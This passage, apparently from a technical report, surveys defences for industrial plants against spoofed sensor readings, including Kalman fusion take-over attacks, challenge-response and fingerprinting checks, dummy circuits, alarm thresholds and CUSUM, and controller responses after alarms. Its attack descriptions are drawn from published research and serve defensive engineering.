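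A more complicated rule can't remove this limit. If the attacker controls so many sensors that the others no longer determine the plant's state, the false readings can describe a different but physically possible state, and no test of the readings alone can distinguish it from the true one. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) reports a mathematical result by Mo and colleagues showing that, in some linear control systems, falsifying only some of the sensors is enough to make the system unstable without triggering its failure detector.

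### Why Kalman fusion is not an agreement rule

The standard way to combine sensors is the Kalman filter, which predicts the state from a model and then corrects the prediction with each measurement. For a single quantity, the correction is

new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. An uncertain prediction or a precise sensor makes K large, so the measurement has more influence. This gives very good estimates when all the sensors work, but it means that the sensor that seems most precise dominates the result. Suppose the pressure sensor's random error is typically 1 cm and the radar gauge's is 3 cm. The best weights for combining the two are then 0.9 and 0.1. If an attacker makes the pressure sensor read a metre too low, the combined level is 90 cm too low.

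Most Kalman filters also have an outlier test, often the chi-squared test, which compares each measurement with the current estimate but not directly with the other sensors' measurements. Once a spoofed sensor has pulled the estimate far enough from the true value, the filter rejects the genuine sensors' measurements as outliers.

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese self-driving system. The software combines GPS, motion sensors and a laser scanner whose measurements it matches to a map. The researchers first calculated how far the best possible sequence of false GPS positions could shift the software's position estimate within ten seconds. In noise-free simulated data, the shift never exceeded 7.6 cm, because the laser scanner quickly corrected the error. In 76% of the time windows from a real four-minute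 drive, the shift was too small to take the car off the road.

But in 14% of the windows it exceeded two metres and grew exponentially. GPS had come to dominate the estimate, and the filter was rejecting the laser scanner's data. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It was strongly associated with high uncertainty in the filter's own estimate or in the position from the laser scanner. Attacks designed to exploit such moments aimed to cause an error large enough to take the car off the road. Given up to two minutes and the best settings for each drive, they succeeded at least 97% of the time on each of six recorded drives. With settings chosen beforehand, the average success rate was 84.2%.

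Zhang, Cheng and colleagues later found in *The Ghost Navigator* that the car's motion, which Shen and colleagues had considered unimportant, also affects whether an attack succeeds. Attacks timed for acceleration or fast cruising succeeded in 82% of attempts to send the car off the road, compared with 59.5% for the earlier method in the same tests. The earlier method probably scored below its previous 97% partly because that figure used the best settings for each drive. Either way, this kind of software still has the weakness.

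A similar take-over could occur in the tank. If foam makes the radar gauge unreliable for a few minutes, the filter relies on the pressure sensor, which an attacker could use to pull the estimate from 3.00 m down to 2.80 m. When the foam clears, the radar gauge correctly reads 3.00 m, 20 cm above the estimate. If the filter's expected difference is about 5 cm, the chi-squared value is 16, far above 3.841, so the filter discards the correct reading. Logging the rejection as a radar fault would hide the attack. The same could happen during start-up, when the plant's model is least reliable.

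Nashimoto and colleagues attacked a Kalman filter that estimates an object's tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* cites their work as an example of defeating sensor fusion. Accounts differ on how many sensors they needed. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* describes sound and magnetic fields falsifying all three, while Xiao and colleagues report that one dominant sensor was enough to distort the result. Both may be true if an attacker can distort the estimate through one sensor but needs all three to control it precisely.

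A plant can still use a Kalman filter, but it should compare the sensors with one another first. If the filter rejects a long series of readings from one sensor, the plant should treat this as a disagreement between sensors, not as proof that the rejected readings are wrong.

### Neural networks that combine sensors

A neural network trained to combine readings can have the same weakness. If engineers train one on records in which the pressure sensor and radar gauge always work, it will learn weights close to 0.9 and 0.1 to keep its average error low. The records contain no pressure readings that contradict the radar gauge, so the network can't learn from them to discount such readings. A larger network might handle the contradiction better or worse, and engineers can find out only by testing it with falsified readings.

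The evidence that one false input can mislead such networks comes from research on automated driving. Researchers altered only the camera images and caused networks that combine them with laser scans to miss objects. Xiao and colleagues describe a related weakness in which object detectors that use laser scans misclassified small clusters of false points. These research demonstrations used inputs with many thousands of values, so, as with adversarial examples, it is unclear how well they apply to a network that reads a few dozen temperatures and flows.

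Training the network on falsified examples may help against the kinds of attack those examples contain. A separate agreement rule in front of the network is easier to analyse, since engineers can calculate the largest error it lets through.

### Checking each sensor against a predicted path

Fang and colleagues designed their method to work even when most of the sensors give false readings. They started with software that learns what normal sequences of readings look like. An attacker can defeat such software by substituting another normal sequence, such as yesterday's tank levels, so the researchers added a check that each sensor follows the path the system is actually on.

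A machine-learning model predicts the next reading from earlier readings that the software accepted. The software subtracts this prediction from each sensor's new reading and rejects the sensor if the difference is outside the range that contained 99.9% of the differences in the training data. The training data contain no attacks, so nobody has to guess what an attack will look like.

An attacker who knows the method could place many false readings just inside the edge of the accepted range. To detect this, a second check counts how many sensors have differences of each size. If more sensors cluster at one value than would be likely based on the training data, the software removes the excess.

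Fang and colleagues tested the method on simulated vehicle positions with up to 50 sensors, of which as many as 40 were false. They compared the error with that of an ideal system that knows which sensors to ignore:

- Against attackers who didn't know the method, the first check alone was practically as accurate as the ideal system.
- Against 40 false readings at the edge of the range, the first check's error was 3.8 times the ideal system's. Adding the second check removed the difference.
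- Against the worst possible attack on both checks, stricter settings kept the error to about twice the ideal. They also raised the error without any attack to about 1.8 times the ideal, because the software discarded more genuine readings.

These results don't contradict the majority limit on voting. The software starts with genuine readings and uses them to predict later ones, so false readings have to match those predictions as well as one another. The software doesn't have this advantage if an attack is already under way when the system starts.

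Small errors can also build up in the prediction. Under the worst-case attack, the error more than tripled over 300,000 readings, which take five minutes at the stated interval of one millisecond. A tank sensor that takes one reading a second would need three and a half days to take that many, but the model errors would also have longer to accumulate.

The larger problem for a plant is that three level sensors are too few for the second check to recognise an unusual cluster. The path prediction is still useful with so few, as a residual test that doesn't require an engineer to write down the plant's equations.

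### Disturbing the process to expose false readings

The methods described so far only observe the plant. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) describes a method that also changes the control commands slightly, so that a false reading no longer fits what the process is doing. It was designed for attacks that falsify several sensors at once.

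A zonotope is a simple geometric shape, such as a box or a slanted box, that software can use to describe a set of possible values:

Z = {c + H·z, with every component of z between −1 and 1}

Here c is the centre, and the columns of H give the directions and lengths in which the set extends. Zonotopes are convenient because adding two of them, or passing one through a linear model, produces another zonotope. The method works in four steps:

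1. The software uses a model and a group of trusted sensors to calculate a zonotope that contains every state the system could be in.
2. For each suspicious sensor, it works out which readings are possible for those states, including the sensor's normal noise. A reading outside this set is false.
3. If the readings are still inside, the software calculates what an attacker's imitation of the system would produce. It then chooses a small extra control command that moves the possible genuine readings away from the imitation.
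4. It repeats this in each cycle until it has identified the false sensors or run out of time.

The attacker in this model knows the system's equations, its normal control law and the alarm threshold, but doesn't include the extra command in the imitation. The method also assumes that the system is linear, that noise never exceeds a known limit, and that the trusted sensors are genuine.

Tian and colleagues simulated a drone on which an attacker falsified the satellite navigation and laser scanner readings together. The drone left its planned path, but a Kalman filter with a chi-squared test raised no alarm. With the extra commands, the software identified the false satellite readings after 17 steps (1.7 seconds) and the false laser readings after 46 (4.6 seconds). The software detected a stronger attack sooner, after 7 and 14 steps.

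The results leave some practical questions open. The software began searching when the attack started, so the simulation doesn't show what would prompt a search in practice. The extra commands could reach 2 m/s² in each direction, about a fifth of gravitational acceleration, which is quite a strong disturbance for a drone. The number of possible combinations of false sensors also doubles with each additional suspect sensor.

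In the tank, the controller could let in an extra 5 litres a second for five minutes, which would raise the level by 15 cm. This would expose a replayed recording, because the rise would be missing from it. It would not expose a sensor that always reads 5 cm too low, since that sensor would still register the rise. An intruder who can read the valve commands could add the rise to the false readings, so the plant would have to keep the extra flow secret from anyone on the control network. A 15 cm rise does no harm in a storage tank, but in a distillation column it could spoil the product, and operators might accept such a test only during start-up or cleaning.

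## Checking the analogue signal that signing cannot cover

Signing can't reveal interference that changes a reading before it is signed, and for some quantities a plant has no second kind of sensor to check the reading against. The remaining option is to examine the sensor's own electrical signal for signs that part of it came from an outside source.

There is much less evidence for such checks than for signatures. Jiang, Long and colleagues reviewed more than 80 studies in *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (2026). They concluded that defences lag well behind attacks and that most proposed hardware defences lack experimental validation. They rate challenge-response and fingerprinting, two of the main approaches, as moderately robust in the text but highly robust in the summary table.

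### Switching off an active sensor

An active sensor sends out energy and measures what comes back. The tank's radar gauge works this way, and so does a magnetic encoder, which measures a motor's speed from the passing teeth of a gear wheel. A thermocouple is passive because it only responds to heat that is already there.

Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, describe a check called PyCRA, which they first published in 2015. The sensor multiplies its normal emission A(t) by a random switching signal u(t):

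B(t) = u(t) · A(t), where u(t) is 0 or 1

When u is 0, the sensor emits nothing and should receive nothing, so any remaining signal comes from another source. An attacker who knows about PyCRA will try to stop transmitting at the same moment, but they can't predict that moment, and their transmitter takes time to shut off.

The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade. In one example, it took 35 milliseconds, while the attacker's signal was gone after 2. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict how its signal should fade, and raises an alarm if the measured signal differs too much from the prediction:

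(1/T) · Σ (y − ŷ)² > threshold

Here y is the measured signal, ŷ is the predicted one, and T is the number of samples in the silent period.

Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on an encoder facing a toothed ring from a Mazda car, while a second coil injected a false speed signal. At 10,000 samples a second, PyCRA reliably detected attackers who took 500 to 700 microseconds to stop transmitting, and at 30,000 it detected those who took only 100 to 200. All the commercial coils the researchers surveyed that were powerful enough for the attack took much longer than 200 microseconds to stop. If the attacker took 10 to 15 milliseconds, PyCRA could usually also identify the false frequency, so the sensor could keep measuring the true speed.

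### How a fast attacker defeats PyCRA

Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), at the Korean university KAIST, reported in *Sampling Race* that they could bypass PyCRA completely. They added it to a medical device that counts the drops in an infusion, then defeated it with a cheap microcontroller and a couple of simple electrical components.

KAIST's *Sampling Race*, a course summary of the paper, points out that PyCRA's only secret is the timing of its switching. Anyone who can observe the sensor's emission can see when it stops. The receiver checks the signal only at intervals, 100 microseconds apart at 10,000 samples a second. An attacker who notices the switch-off and stops transmitting before the next sample goes undetected. Stopping that quickly is difficult with a large coil but much easier with a light source. A device that repeats a radar gauge's pulses with a slight delay would not need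 to notice the switch-off, since it would have nothing to repeat once the pulses stopped.

Shoukry and colleagues do not appear to have answered this objection in print. Their 2016 paper does add a further defence, the confusion phase, but it came out three months before the objection. After each silence, the sensor restarts at a fraction 1/β of its normal strength for a random time. Because of background noise, an attacker then needs about β² times as long to notice the restart, and one who resumes too early gives the attack away. If the chance of such a mistake is q at each challenge, the chance of detection after K challenges is at least

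1 − (1 − q)^K

If each challenge has a 1% chance of exposing the attacker (q = 1%), 300 challenges would do so with a probability of 95%. But this mainly catches attackers who misjudge when to resume, and it might not stop a device that repeats whatever it receives.

Later researchers changed what the attacker has to guess. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* describes a laser scanner that gives each pulse a random shape and rejects echoes with a different one, although a delayed copy of the pulse would still have the right shape. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* explains another method, which switches the sensor itself on and off in a secret pattern, so it also works with passive sensors. The converter takes two samples for each bit of the secret, and the bit determines which sample is taken with the sensor off. Radio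 interference in the wiring continues while the sensor is off, so it produces a signal when there should be almost none.

With a 16-bit secret, an attacker has a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing the whole pattern. Zhang (2022), in *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Embedded Systems*, develops a similar method that varies the sensor's power supply. A passive sensor emits nothing that would reveal the pattern, though its circuit may leak some of it. A level sensor that reports once a second can easily take the 32 samples needed for each reading. But if sound is shaking a pressure sensor's diaphragm, switching off the sensor removes the false signal along with the true one, so the check does not detect the attack.

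### Recognising a sensor by its noise

A sensor's readings fluctuate slightly even when the measured quantity is constant. Small manufacturing differences give each sensor its own pattern of fluctuation, which can serve as a fingerprint. *NoiSense* (Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa, 2017) tested this on 21 industrial instruments in two water testbeds and 23 cheap distance sensors. Its software described every two minutes of readings with eight statistics, such as the average, the spread and the strongest frequencies. A classifier then used these statistics to decide which sensor of that type had produced the readings.

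| Sensor type | Sensors compared | Correct identification |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial ultrasonic level sensor | 3 | 90% |
| Differential-pressure transmitter | 8 | 92.5% |
| Electromagnetic flow meter, first testbed | 4 | 96% |
| Electromagnetic flow meter, second testbed | 4 | 98.2% |
| Radar level gauge | 2 | 99% |
| Cheap ultrasonic sensor, 5-volt version | 15 | 97.7% |
| Cheap ultrasonic sensor, 3.3-volt version | 5 | 97.4% |
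| Cheap single-transducer sonar | 3 | 90% |

The radar test used only two sensors, so guessing would be right half the time and the result is less impressive than it looks. For the 20 cheap ultrasonic sensors, accuracy stayed at 96–98% whether the classifier had to choose among 5, 10, 15 or all 20. This suggests that the method would work with a few dozen sensors, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform in a plant with thousands.

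Even at 97% accuracy, the check would raise many false alarms. Running it every two minutes means 720 checks a day, and a genuine sensor would fail about 22 of them. At the pressure transmitters' 92.5%, it would fail 54. The plant could wait for several failed checks in a row before raising an alarm, but it would then take longer to detect spoofing.

The method also can't check the tank's level sensor while the tank is filling, which is when a false reading is most dangerous. Sloshing adds its own noise, so Ahmed and colleagues fingerprinted the level sensors only while the water was still. When the tank fills at 20 litres a second, the level rises 24 cm in the two minutes needed for one check.

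In a separate test, an attacker's transmitter sent false echoes to the cheap ultrasonic sensors, and the software detected the attack with 99.3–100% accuracy. However, its classifier was trained on labelled examples of that attack, so it might do worse against an unfamiliar one. Ahmed and colleagues also offer a proof that any injected signal changes the fingerprint, but it shows only that the ratio of signal to noise changes, which also happens when a genuine echo gets stronger.

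A replayed recording contains the right noise, so it passes the check. To prevent this, Ahmed and colleagues propose placing a second transmitter on a buoy in the tank. At random moments, it would send echoes that indicate a level very close to the true one, which would change the noise without disturbing the controller. A recording would lack this change, and an attacker would need about a minute to learn to imitate it. Ahmed and colleagues report no test of this. A signed counter is a simpler defence against replay over the network.

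A fingerprint also can't show that the sensor was trustworthy to begin with. Wang and colleagues hid malicious circuits in 14 sensors. While inactive, the circuits changed the sensors' drift, background noise and response time by less than 5% on average. If a plant took its first fingerprint after installing such a sensor, the fingerprint would include the circuit's effects as part of the normal pattern.

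### Recognising a sensor by its electrical response

Instead of waiting for noise, a plant can send a test current through the sensor, as Lorenz and colleagues did with temperature sensors. Their stored record covers 1,000 frequencies between 1 kilohertz and 1 megahertz. A later check repeats only a few of these, ten in their main test, and calculates the difference:

error = √[(1/P) · Σ (x̂ − x)²]

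Here P is the number of frequencies, x̂ is the stored response and x is the new one. The check fails if the error exceeds a threshold.

Lorenz and colleagues calculate that a second attempt after each failure would reduce the rate of false rejections from 2.9% to 0.084%. With hourly checks, that would mean one false alarm about every 50 days instead of two every three days. This holds only if the two failures are unrelated, but a warm day that caused the first would probably also cause the second.

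In the sensor model whose individual units were hardest to tell apart, the response was almost flat above 200 kilohertz. Lorenz and colleagues recommend testing such sensors only at frequencies where individual units differ. They used a laboratory signal generator and an oscilloscope, and had not yet found cheap, low-power parts that could do the same job in the field.

### A PUF at the measurement layer

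Lorenz and colleagues list research designs for light, pressure and capacitance sensors with a built-in physically unclonable function (PUF), whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing differences. Each measurement leaves the circuit with proof of its origin, but all of these designs need new sensor chips. *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (Oun, Das and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for existing plants.

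The PUF in this design uses 18 small transistor circuits to produce an 18-bit response. While the sensor is known to be working, the software records which responses occur near 16 set levels, spaced 20 units apart. In operation, it checks whether the current response was recorded for the current level. Between the set levels, it keeps its last result. The software also checks for sudden jumps by comparing the range of the latest readings with the largest range seen during recording.

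In the test by Oun and colleagues, only the controller was real hardware. They simulated the water tank and emulated the PUF in software, using recorded transistor data. During 5.18 hours of normal operation, the system classified 99.97% of 286,281 samples correctly. It also flagged all 12 injected anomalies: three spikes, six readings stuck at the top or bottom of the range, and three activations of a simulated malicious circuit that subtracted a constant from the level.

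The remaining 0.03% were 72 false alarms. At about 15 decisions a second, that rate would produce roughly 334 false alarms a day from a single sensor. The false alarms occurred in five of the eleven half-hour periods. Each of those five had 13 to 16, about as many as the decisions the system makes in a second. If each group was a single episode, operators would see about 23 episodes a day, which is still far too many. Oun and colleagues suggest that a longer recording phase might reduce the number.

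More seriously, the PUF seems to have contributed nothing to detection. According to the system's output codes, the test for sudden jumps caught every anomaly, and the PUF check caused every false alarm. A few lines of ordinary software could have produced the same detections without any false alarms. An attacker who changed the reading gradually would probably have passed both checks.

The PUF also reads the level from the controller's memory, after conversion, so it never measures the sensor's voltage. If its response depends only on the stored number, a false reading of 100 will produce the same response as a genuine one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a PUF can detect a false analogue signal.

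### Dummy sensors

A simpler check is to build a second circuit that picks up the same interference as the sensor but can't measure the process. In *Transduction Shield* (2021), Tu, Tida and colleagues copied a load cell's circuit, including its amplifier and wire length. (A load cell measures force or weight.) The copy doesn't need a working transducer. For example, an ordinary resistor can replace a strain gauge, and a plain wire of the same length can replace a thermocouple.

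Without interference, the dummy's output stays at a constant value, b. Interference shifts both circuits by about the same amount, so software can subtract the shift:

corrected reading = s − p · (d − b)

Here s is the sensor's output, d is the dummy's output, and p is a factor, normally 1, that compensates for small differences between the circuits.

The researchers exposed the pair to radio signals between 10 and 1,000 megahertz from a metre away. Correction reduced the largest error in the load cell's output from 10.39 volts to 1.07, and the average error in the most sensitive frequency range from 4.88 volts to 0.50. If 10 volts represented the tank's full 5 m, the largest remaining error would be about 54 cm. A plant should therefore use the dummy mainly to raise an alarm, and treat the corrected reading as a temporary substitute at best.

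The alarm threshold was 250 millivolts, which would be 12.5 cm on the same scale, so smaller false signals could go undetected. Tu and colleagues built the circuits by hand on a plug-in board, and mismatches between them made detection less accurate at frequencies where interference had a weaker effect. A manufacturer could match the two circuits more closely by putting them in one package.

Dummy circuits are particularly useful for pressure, which is hard to measure in a second way. In the same study, interference made a tyre pump set to 29.5 psi inflate a tyre to 36 psi. A dummy circuit should respond to such interference, but not to sound that moves the real sensor's diaphragm.

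### Paired converters

Aliasing depends on the sampling rate, so two converters that sample at different rates will show a genuine slow signal at the same frequency but will usually show an aliased one at different frequencies. In *ADC-Bank*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used this to detect sound attacks on motion sensors. Their software compares the main frequencies in each converter's output and flags a possible attack if they differ.

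For one gyroscope, a tone of 22,785 hertz produced these false frequencies:

| Samples per second | False frequency |
|---|---|
| 250 | 35 Hz |
| 280 | 105 Hz |
| 700 | 315 Hz |
| 920 | 215 Hz |
| 1,000 | 215 Hz |

The last two rows show how badly chosen rates can fail. Both 920 and 1,000 divide evenly into 23,000, so both converters record a tone 215 hertz below that frequency as the same signal. Zhang and colleagues recommend using more than two converters, with rates that share no common factor. For example, 919 and 1,001 share none, and the smallest number both divide into evenly is 919,919. A tone near that frequency would be far above the gyroscope's sensitive range.

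In the tank, paired converters could expose the kind of aliasing that IOActive demonstrated. They would not detect interference that an amplifier has turned into a constant shift, because every converter would receive the same false voltage. A dummy circuit can detect that interference. Zhang and colleagues tested only motion sensors, and there is no comparable evidence for process instruments.

### Upkeep and where each check is worth adding

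None of these checks detects a real change in conditions right at the sensor, such as a warmed thermometer housing. Most also need a new reference after someone replaces the sensor. Anyone who can replace the reference could register a false sensor as genuine, so the plant should require the same approval for this as for a new signing key.

The table combines published results with inferences from each check's design, because few of the tests covered ageing or large temperature changes.

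| Check | Effect of ageing and temperature | After replacing the sensor | When it is worth adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCRA | The sensor departs from its model, which gives an attacker more room | Fit a new model | When buying an active sensor that has no backup, if attackers are unlikely to have fast equipment |
| Secret on-off pattern | Small shifts in the signal expected while the sensor is off | Measure that signal again | For an important passive sensor exposed to radio interference |
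| Noise fingerprint | Level sensors' fingerprints lasted six months in a testbed; harsher conditions are untested | Retrain, as after any maintenance | For slow processes with steady periods, when there is no money for hardware |
| Electrical response | Temperature shifts the response; ageing is untested | Record the new sensor's responses before installation | As an occasional check for swapped sensors, once suitable field equipment exists |
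| PUF | Real transistors drift, which the emulation did not test | Repeat the recording phase | Not until tests on real hardware show that the PUF itself detects attacks |
| Dummy circuit | Partly cancels out if both circuits drift alike | Match the circuits again, or replace both | For pressure, weight or temperature sensors with no second modality |
| Paired converters | Very little, because the check depends on sampling rates | Nothing, if the rates still suit the new sensor | For vibration and other fast signals, where filters may not stop aliasing |

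## Setting alarm thresholds and deciding what happens when sensors disagree

Agreement rules, residual tests and noise fingerprints all compare a number with a threshold. A lower threshold detects smaller false readings but causes more false alarms, so the plant's operators have to balance the two. They also have to decide in advance what the controller does after an alarm, because there may be only minutes to react.

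### How often a threshold raises false alarms

Even a very low false-alarm rate causes many alarms when a controller tests its readings constantly. A test that runs ten times a second makes 864,000 decisions a day, so a rate of 0.1% means 864 false alarms a day. To get only one a month, the plant needs a rate of about 4 in 100 million. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use the general relation

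false-alarm rate = 1 / average number of tests between false alarms

A single-sample test, such as the chi-squared test, raises an alarm if

r² / σ² > α

where r is the residual, σ is its normal standard deviation and α is the threshold. An attacker can therefore keep up an error of √α · σ without causing an alarm. The table shows this error for a tank level sensor with a σ of 1 cm, assuming that its normal errors follow a bell curve.

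| False-alarm rate per test | False alarms at ten tests a second | False alarms at one test a second | Largest undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43,200 a day | 4,320 a day | 2.0 cm |
| 0.1% | 864 a day | 86 a day | 3.3 cm |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 a day | 1 a day | 4.4 cm |
| 4 in 100 million | 1 a month | 1 in ten months | 5.5 cm |

Raising the threshold by only 2.2 cm cuts false alarms from 864 a day to one a month, because very large random errors are extremely rare on a bell curve. In practice, splashes, bubbles and electrical disturbances cause more large errors than a bell curve would, and a plant would need many months of records to measure such a low rate directly. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, derive a threshold from an upper limit on the noise, without needing its exact distribution. They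 prove limits on both false alarms and missed attacks, though the second limit holds only for attacks above a certain strength.

The table also covers only one test. A plant with 500 tests, each with one false alarm a month, would have about 17 false alarms a day.

Tolerating false alarms also helps an attacker hide. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes hidden attacks, which cross the threshold exactly as often as normal noise does. Staff who only count alarms would see no change, so they should also check whether the readings that trigger the alarms all deviate in the same direction.

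### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

A single-sample test forgets each residual as soon as it has checked it. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

C_k = max(0, C_(k−1) + r_k²/σ² − b)

The detector raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold τ, then resets C to zero. For a working sensor, r²/σ² averages 1, so the constant b has to be larger than 1, or C would climb even without an attack. With b = 2, C normally keeps falling back to zero.

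To avoid an alarm indefinitely, an attacker must keep r²/σ² at or below b on average. The largest steady error is therefore √b · σ, or 1.4 cm for the tank's sensor. The single-sample test with one false alarm a month allows an error √(α/b) times as large, or 3.9 times here. Raising τ makes false alarms rarer without changing the 1.4 cm limit.

Raising τ slows detection only slightly. At ten tests a second, a τ of about 36 gives one false alarm a month. If an attacker adds a constant 2 cm to the sensor's normal noise, each reading raises the CUSUM total by 1 + 2² − 2 = 3 on average, so CUSUM raises an alarm after about 12 readings, or just over a second. The single-sample test raises an alarm only when random error pushes a reading past 5.5 cm, which takes about seven minutes on average. Both figures hold only if the prediction does not follow the false reading.

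CUSUM is weaker against a single large error. If the total is zero, one reading can be wrong by √(τ + b) · σ, or 6.2 cm, without an alarm. Running both tests covers both cases but roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

Murguia and Ruths compared the two tests on a simulated chemical reactor with three measurements. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the attacker's limit was only 1.28 times as large under the single-sample test as under CUSUM, because α was 9.8. CUSUM's advantage grows as the permitted false-alarm rate falls. The comparison assumes an attacker who knows the plant's model, every reading and the running total. That total stays inside the detector, so an intruder on the network would normally have to guess it.

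Their limits also apply only to processes in which a disturbance fades by itself. A tank's level does not return to its old value, so errors in the estimate accumulate. If the software corrects its estimate by a tenth of each residual once a second, an attacker could shift the estimate by a metre in three minutes under the 5.5 cm threshold. With CUSUM, the same shift would take about 12 minutes. The attacker could also pause to let the CUSUM total fall. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) points out that strict limits on false alarms require a high threshold and so favour such on-off attacks.

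### Why most alarms are not attacks

Suppose attackers spoof the tank's level sensors once in ten years and the test always detects it. If the test also raises one false alarm a month, there will be 121 alarms in those ten years and only one will be from an attack, so a given alarm has less than a 1% chance of being an attack.

Faulty equipment further lowers the chance that an alarm means an attack. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes detectors that check whether SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working plant built for research, follows physical rules. The detectors raised no false alarms in normal operation, but a valve that opens too slowly triggers the same alarm as an attack. The researchers do not count this as a false alarm, because the detectors cannot distinguish a natural fault from an attack. Staff therefore cannot tell from the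 alarm alone whether the plant is under attack.

The distinction often matters little to the controller at first, because it should stop relying on a reading that is wrong by a metre whether the cause is an intruder or a clogged tube. Staff can establish the cause afterwards using signature checks, maintenance records and network logs.

Test datasets hide the base-rate problem because they contain so many attacks. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the SWaT dataset in which 12.14% of the samples come from attacks. On that dataset, a detector that flags 90% of attack samples and 1% of normal ones would be right in 93% of its alarms. At one sample a second, five minutes of attack in ten years is about one sample in a million. With attacks that rare, the same detector would be right in only about one of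 every 11,000 alarms.

### How learned detectors perform

Many studies of machine-learning detectors report an F1 score, which combines recall, the share of attack samples that the detector flags, with precision, the share of flagged samples that are attacks. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), for example, reports a precision of 89.68% and an F1 score of 58.25% on WADI, a dataset from a water-distribution testbed, which implies a recall of only about 43%. On HAI, another industrial testbed, it reports a precision of 90.07% and an F1 score of 73.30%, which implies a recall of about 62%. An operator cannot tell from precision or F1 how many false alarms to expect in a day, and the detector's precision would fall sharply in a plant where attacks are rare.

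Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, fixed the false-alarm rate before comparing 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and on recordings from a real liquid-sodium test facility. With one decision every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. The table compares the share of disturbed readings flagged at the 0.1% rate by the best of four classical methods, most of them statistical, and by the better of two neural networks.

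| Disturbance added to the data | Real facility, classical | Real facility, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several thermocouples shifted together | 100% | 12% | – | – |
| Related readings shifted consistently | 100% | 2% | 100% | 41% |
| Slow drift with dropouts | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Control loop made unstable | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Artificial oscillation in the flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
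| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The neural networks did much worse on the real facility than on the simulator, so a good result on simulated data is only a weak reason to buy a detector. None of the methods caught replay at this rate. A signed counter stops replay over the network with little overhead.

A plant also shouldn't rely on a single detector. One of the classical methods, which looks for sudden changes, could not detect a constant offset and rated a frozen sensor less suspicious than a healthy one. Methods that compare levels detected the frozen sensor easily.

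Blakely's results may not hold for plants that often change their operating conditions. About 96% of the segments in the real recording showed steady operation, and none included a start-up or shutdown. He expects neural networks to do better in a changing plant, but did not test this. He also tested the detectors on a period included in their training data, so the results don't show how well they would work after later changes in the process.

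Evidence from power grids suggests that normal changes cause many false alarms. *Sherlock* (2025) tested five published detectors on a grid dataset with 18 attacks:

| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms | False alarms caused by harmless events |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 16 | 33 | 33 |
| GeCo | 15 | 94 | 30 |
| Seq2SeqNN | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| PASAD | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Invariant | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers had already removed measurements affected by maintenance and switching, which would be harder to do in a working control room. The two best detectors took 76 and 81 seconds on average to detect an attack. The tank's level could rise by about 16 cm in that time.

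Attackers have defeated some of these systems by adapting their false readings to the detector. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) cut recall on WADI from 0.68 to 0.12 by falsifying 4 of 82 sensors. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) defeated three of four published detectors.

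Sensor drift also causes false alarms, because the detector's model of normal operation gradually becomes outdated. Retraining fixes this but can let an attacker corrupt the training data. When Ozbek and colleagues added attack samples to supposedly normal training data, detectors that judge a reading by its distance from similar ones were affected most, while several simpler methods remained fairly stable. *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) uses two thresholds to separate sensor offsets from real contamination in a water network. This helps with ordinary drift, but a detector that accepts slow offsets may also accept those introduced by an attacker. Staff should therefore check a drifting sensor against a reference before the software accepts its shifted readings as normal.

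### What the controller does after an alarm

The controller's choice depends on how much time is left before the process reaches a dangerous limit:

time available = (limit − highest credible level) / fastest possible rise

Suppose the pressure sensor reads 3 m and the radar gauge reads 4 m. The float switch is at 4.5 m, and the level can rise by 2 mm a second. Until someone knows which sensor is wrong, the controller should plan for a level of 4 m, which could reach the switch in 250 seconds. If both credible readings were close to 3 m, it would have about 750 seconds.

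The table lists six responses, from least to most disruptive. The times shown are for a true level of 3 m and a permitted error of 10 cm.

| Response | Time available in the tank | Harm if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the sensor | Until its repair, if enough trusted sensors remain | Less protection against the next fault |
| Hold the last value | 50 seconds at the fastest rise | A small deviation from the target |
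| Use an estimate | About 33 minutes, if the flow meters are genuine | A slow drift in the level |
| Hand over to a simple conventional controller | No fixed limit, if it has a trusted sensor | Higher energy use or less consistent product |
| Hand over to operators | 12.5 minutes to take effective action | Extra work and possible mistakes |
| Shut down | Must start early enough for the valves to close | Lost production and a restart |

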